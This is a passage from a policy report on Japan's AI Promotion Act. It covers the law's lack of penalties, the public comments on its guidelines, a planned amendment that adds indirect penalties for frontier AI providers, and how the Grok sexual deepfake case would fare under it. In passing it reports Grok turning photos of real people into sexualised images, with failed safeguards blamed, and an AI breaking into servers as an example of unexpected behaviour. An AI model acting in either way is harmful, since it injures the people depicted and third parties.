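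Atsushi Okada, a lawyer at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, put more emphasis on using the existing Act. He urged the government to use its investigative powers quickly against malicious infringements of rights. He also urged it to make earning money from AI easier for copyright owners willing to license their work. X and Grok do not appear in the minutes, which are a summary. Onoda's closing remarks dealt with the national AI plan and training AI specialists.

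In the Grok case, officials could have taken the quick action Okada wanted. Article 16 had been in force for seven months, the pictures were public, and officials had surveyed sexual deepfakes the previous year. They could have examined a sample of Grok's output in the first days of January and sent X formal guidance within a week or two. That would have put specific demands on record and made it easier to judge X's changes against them. Ikegai's difficulty would have remained, because X could have left the guidance unanswered too.

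## Whether the powers are adequate, and the plan to add penalties

The argument for leaving the Act unchanged depends on companies usually following official advice without the threat of a penalty. By November 2026 the government had stopped relying on voluntary compliance for the most dangerous AI systems, but still did for sexual deepfakes.

### The case for advice without penalties

The two panels that prepared the Act argued that soft rules are quicker to write than laws. The Article 13 guidelines, which advise companies, public bodies and citizens on the proper use of AI, are evidence for this. The Cabinet Office opened an outline of them for comment on 21 November 2025, and the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guidelines four weeks later, on 19 December.

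The outline drew 352 comments, 54 from organisations and 298 from individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Outline Guidelines* (2025). Officials chose and edited the comments they printed and left out the names, so the document shows arguments people made but not how many people held each view.

One commenter warned that fixed requirements could delay new uses of a fast-moving technology, and asked for a framework that leaves room for judgement. Another reminded officials that the Diet, in a resolution attached to the Act, had told them to protect trade secrets when investigating and advising companies, and to avoid heavy burdens or excessive demands for disclosure. Diet members had also called for firmer action on deepfake pornography, but such action can conflict with these protections when only the company knows how its safeguards work.

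Reputational risk may partly substitute for penalties. One Asia Lawyers warns companies against doing nothing just because the Act has no penalties, since the guidelines fill in what the law leaves open. But the guidelines do not define "appropriateness" or set mandatory standards, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). They cover overseas companies, but only through voluntary measures, so a company can claim to follow them while changing very little.

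The government also relies on existing law. When a commenter asked for that law to be enforced equally against Japanese and foreign companies, the Cabinet Office replied that it remained the basis of its approach. For new risks and malicious cases, the office said it would first establish the facts and then act with other ministries where necessary. The arrests over sexual deepfakes show that existing law can work against individual users.

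Cloud providers cut off deepfake web apps and OpenAI promised changes to Sora, both without the threat of a penalty. But as far as published accounts show, neither was responding to official advice, so these cases are little evidence that such advice works.

### Why critics think advice is too weak

Many of the doubts concern foreign companies. One commenter wrote that overseas businesses were already offering services in Japan without following the Agency for Cultural Affairs' paper on AI and copyright, and questioned how many would disclose their training data voluntarily.

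The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, made a similar complaint in *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026) about draft principles on copyright and transparency that a government panel had approved in August 2026. The principles had no legal force and carried no penalties. They are separate from the AI Promotion Act but, like the Act, depend on the goodwill of companies in Japan and abroad.

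Another commenter challenged the panels' claim that regulation would make Japanese companies too cautious. The commenter argued that companies did not know how much internal control was enough, that working it out was a burden that slowed innovation, and that a law with minimum duties and penalties would settle the question. This is a good objection, because a vague guideline can also lead a careful company to do more than anyone intended.

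Several commenters wanted binding rules on deepfakes. One called for compulsory labels and penalties after a town's official account warned residents about a bear that appeared only in an AI-generated picture. The Cabinet Office replied that it had added a passage on technology for identifying AI-generated material. Labels would help with false bear sightings but much less with sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate the person shown even when everyone knows the image is fake.

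Another commenter wanted developers to remove child sexual abuse images from training data, arguing that users will always find ways around limits on a system's output. The Cabinet Office answered that the guidelines mention the importance of high-quality data, which hardly addresses the point.

The Act also sets no deadline for helping victims. One commenter asked for a body, connected to the government's guidance under the Act, to which the public could report problems. The Cabinet Office pointed to a footnote in the guidelines that suggests companies tell users whom to contact, which leaves victims dealing with the company. Since April 2025, another law, the Information Distribution Platform Act, has required the largest social networks to answer takedown requests, generally within a week. The networks can still refuse, and the tool that made the image stays in use.

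### The finding that some companies did not cooperate

Official evidence of a problem appeared in a draft by the review working group, the Cabinet Office expert group on amending the Act. The group wrote on 18 November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with surveys the state carried out under Article 16. *Penalties Only for Ignoring Reports or Orders in Draft AI Law Review* (2026), an article on the small news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, quotes the passage.

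The draft does not name the businesses or the surveys, so it is unclear whether X was one of them. It also does not give the number of refusals or distinguish businesses that never replied from those that answered only in part. Two refusals could ruin a study if they came from the five companies that mattered most, but would be only a nuisance among hundreds.

Even without those details, the finding weakens the case for a duty without a penalty. Article 7 already required companies to cooperate, and some evidently did not, which counts in favour of regulation under the panels' test. But the working group was arguing for new powers, so it had more reason to mention the failures than to describe the surveys that went well.

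Members had discussed Article 16 at their first meeting, on 28 October. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026) reports that one member said voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. The minutes do not name the speakers, but the seven members include Naoto Ikegai and Atsushi Okada, who had pointed out Article 16's weaknesses in April.

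Another view in the minutes was that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, so it was unclear whether the government could ask for reports when there was only a risk of one. The article's general wording on studies probably covers such a risk, but a company could use the doubt as an excuse not to answer.

### The powers other authorities had over Grok

Britain's Ofcom can require a company to provide information and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. Both pursued investigations of X even after it restricted Grok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has the power to sue, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. None of the three had fined X over Grok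 when X announced its main restrictions on 14 January, so if their powers influenced that decision, it was through the threat of their use. Japan could make no comparable threat under the AI Promotion Act.

### From the first draft to the outline of a bill

The government began its review and set up the working group over fears that highly capable AI would put lives in danger through misuse or unexpected behavior, not because of Grok. The second national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in July 2026, had already promised an "active and constant review" of the Act and related rules, as One Asia Lawyers noted.

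Officials presented a first draft on 11 November. They classified cases by the AI system's performance and the type of risk. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a system above a certain level of performance poses one of certain specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases.

The draft also separated companies that provide AI services from people who use them. Officials thought that criminal law and industry-specific laws could deal with most misuse by users, but that no existing law adequately covered providers. They proposed that providers take safety measures and report to the government, which could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site ITHome in *Japan Considers Penalties for Frontier AI Out of Control* (2026), the aim was to deal with malicious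 companies that refused to talk to the government.

The draft of 18 November, which members considered without meeting in person, was more specific. It covered AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could seriously disrupt society. The group rejected a single law for all AI risks and kept existing laws and guidelines for problems in particular fields.

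Under the group's two-part reporting duty, a provider would have to report serious harm when it occurred, and the government could also demand information. Penalties would be "indirect", meaning a company would face one for ignoring the government's demands, but not simply for having poor safeguards. The group also wanted a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

Foreign companies would come under the law if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The group considered this a matter of course, but the draft sets no threshold for usage or performance. Enforcement may also be difficult against anonymous websites abroad, which, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, may have no operations in Japan or business to protect there.

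The working group discussed the outline of the bill on 27 November. As *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes it, providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and AI operators would have to report serious incidents. Another Kyodo report relayed by ITHome, *Japan Plans to Amend AI Law* (2026), adds that users would be exempt from penalties and gives more detail on the duties. Together with the earlier drafts, these accounts suggest the following procedure:

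1. The provider takes safety measures. For example, it makes its AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or biological weapons, and prevents it from breaking into other companies' servers.
2. The provider reports serious incidents and answers official demands for information. Under the 18 November draft, failing to report could itself lead to a penalty.
3. If the government finds the safety measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
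4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government issues an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

A provider would therefore get at least two warnings before a penalty for weak safeguards. At the group's first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The group opposed direct penalties in its 18 November draft, and the accounts of the outline do not mention emergency orders.

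### The reported fine and prison term

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term at one year, but gives no source for either figure. The Jiji report and the Kyodo account on ITHome mention penalties without amounts, and the draft of 18 November left the type and size of the penalties open. The figures may come from a later government paper, but they are unconfirmed.

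If the reported fine is correct, it is small for a global AI company. The comparison that Japanese officials gave the working group lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for providers of general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, and a maximum civil penalty of $1 million under state laws such as California's. A prison term might worry executives more, especially those working in Japan, but Faisal does not say who in a company would be liable.

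Faisal also reports that officials could inspect companies' premises, punish false reports and publicly name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. These details are as uncertain as the fine, though inspections would fit the working group's plan to let the government demand information. An express power to name companies would remove the doubt over whether Article 16 allows naming.

The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects it to do so in the 2027 ordinary session. Ordinary sessions usually open in January. Until a bill passes and takes effect, Article 16 remains as it was during the Grok case.

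### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office asked the companies about AI risks in general, giving cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons as examples, and about the rules they thought necessary. It withheld from publication the papers submitted by Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised three of the others.

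Anthropic Japan gave the clearest support for binding rules. It called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient and favoured government oversight limited to those building the most advanced models. These developers would have to report serious incidents and publish risk reports every six months. Anthropic also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and its reports under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process to count in Japan.

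Google was more cautious, advising against a rigid approach and against duties that companies must meet before releasing a system. It wanted incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover mainly events that had caused serious damage in Japan. But it thought safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its model for others to run.

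SB Intuitions, a Japanese language model developer in the SoftBank group, wanted the government to ask only for necessary information and to protect trade secrets. It was also concerned that a law would burden only companies in Japan if it did not reach services run from abroad. This gives a Japanese company a good commercial reason to support enforcement against foreign rivals.

The 18 November draft accommodates many of these requests, calling for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and coverage of foreign services. In Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary, none of the three companies' positions deals with sexual images.

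### How the Grok case would go under the planned law

If the planned law had been in force in January 2026, it might well have covered xAI. The company offers a powerful language model as well as an image tool, and being based abroad would not exempt it. Whether Grok had enough users in Japan would depend on a threshold the government has not set, and on whether officials counted everyone on X or only those who used Grok.

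But the law would probably not have covered the harm. A tool that undresses people in photos does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Grok was also doing what users asked, whereas the example of unexpected behaviour in the Kyodo account is an AI breaking into another company's servers. Someone could still argue that Grok behaved unexpectedly, since a post from its own account blamed lapses in safeguards. The 18 November draft would leave sexual images to existing laws and guidelines, and the published accounts of the 27 November outline do not mention such images.

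The duty to report "serious incidents" is the vaguest part of the outline. A broad definition could cover the mass production of sexual images of children, in which case xAI would have had to report what happened. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the government intends such a broad definition. A report alone would also not let officials order changes to an image tool if the safety duties covered only cyberattacks and weapons.

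The Cabinet Office would therefore still have had only the same request and Article 16 to rely on. The law would be even less likely to cover specialised deepfake apps. The working group is considering an exemption for services whose specialised design makes them low-risk. It measures risk by the potential for attacks and major disruption, so an app that only swaps faces into pornography would be a likely candidate.

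If the bill had covered sexual images, the Cabinet Office could have demanded answers from X and xAI and penalised them for refusing. It could then have recommended that they stop Grok from editing photos of real people into sexualised ones, and ordered this if nothing changed. Even a fast procedure would have taken days or weeks, which is too slow for a surge of that size, so an emergency order would have suited the case better. Victims would still have needed another law to get existing images removed.

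Under the current plan, a company could still refuse to answer questions about sexual deepfakes without penalty. The government could close part of this gap without regulating every image tool by applying the planned duty to answer official questions in all Article 16 studies of harm, while keeping the safety duties and orders for the most capable systems. That would address the non-cooperation the working group reported, and go some way towards the compulsory disclosure one of its members suggested in October.
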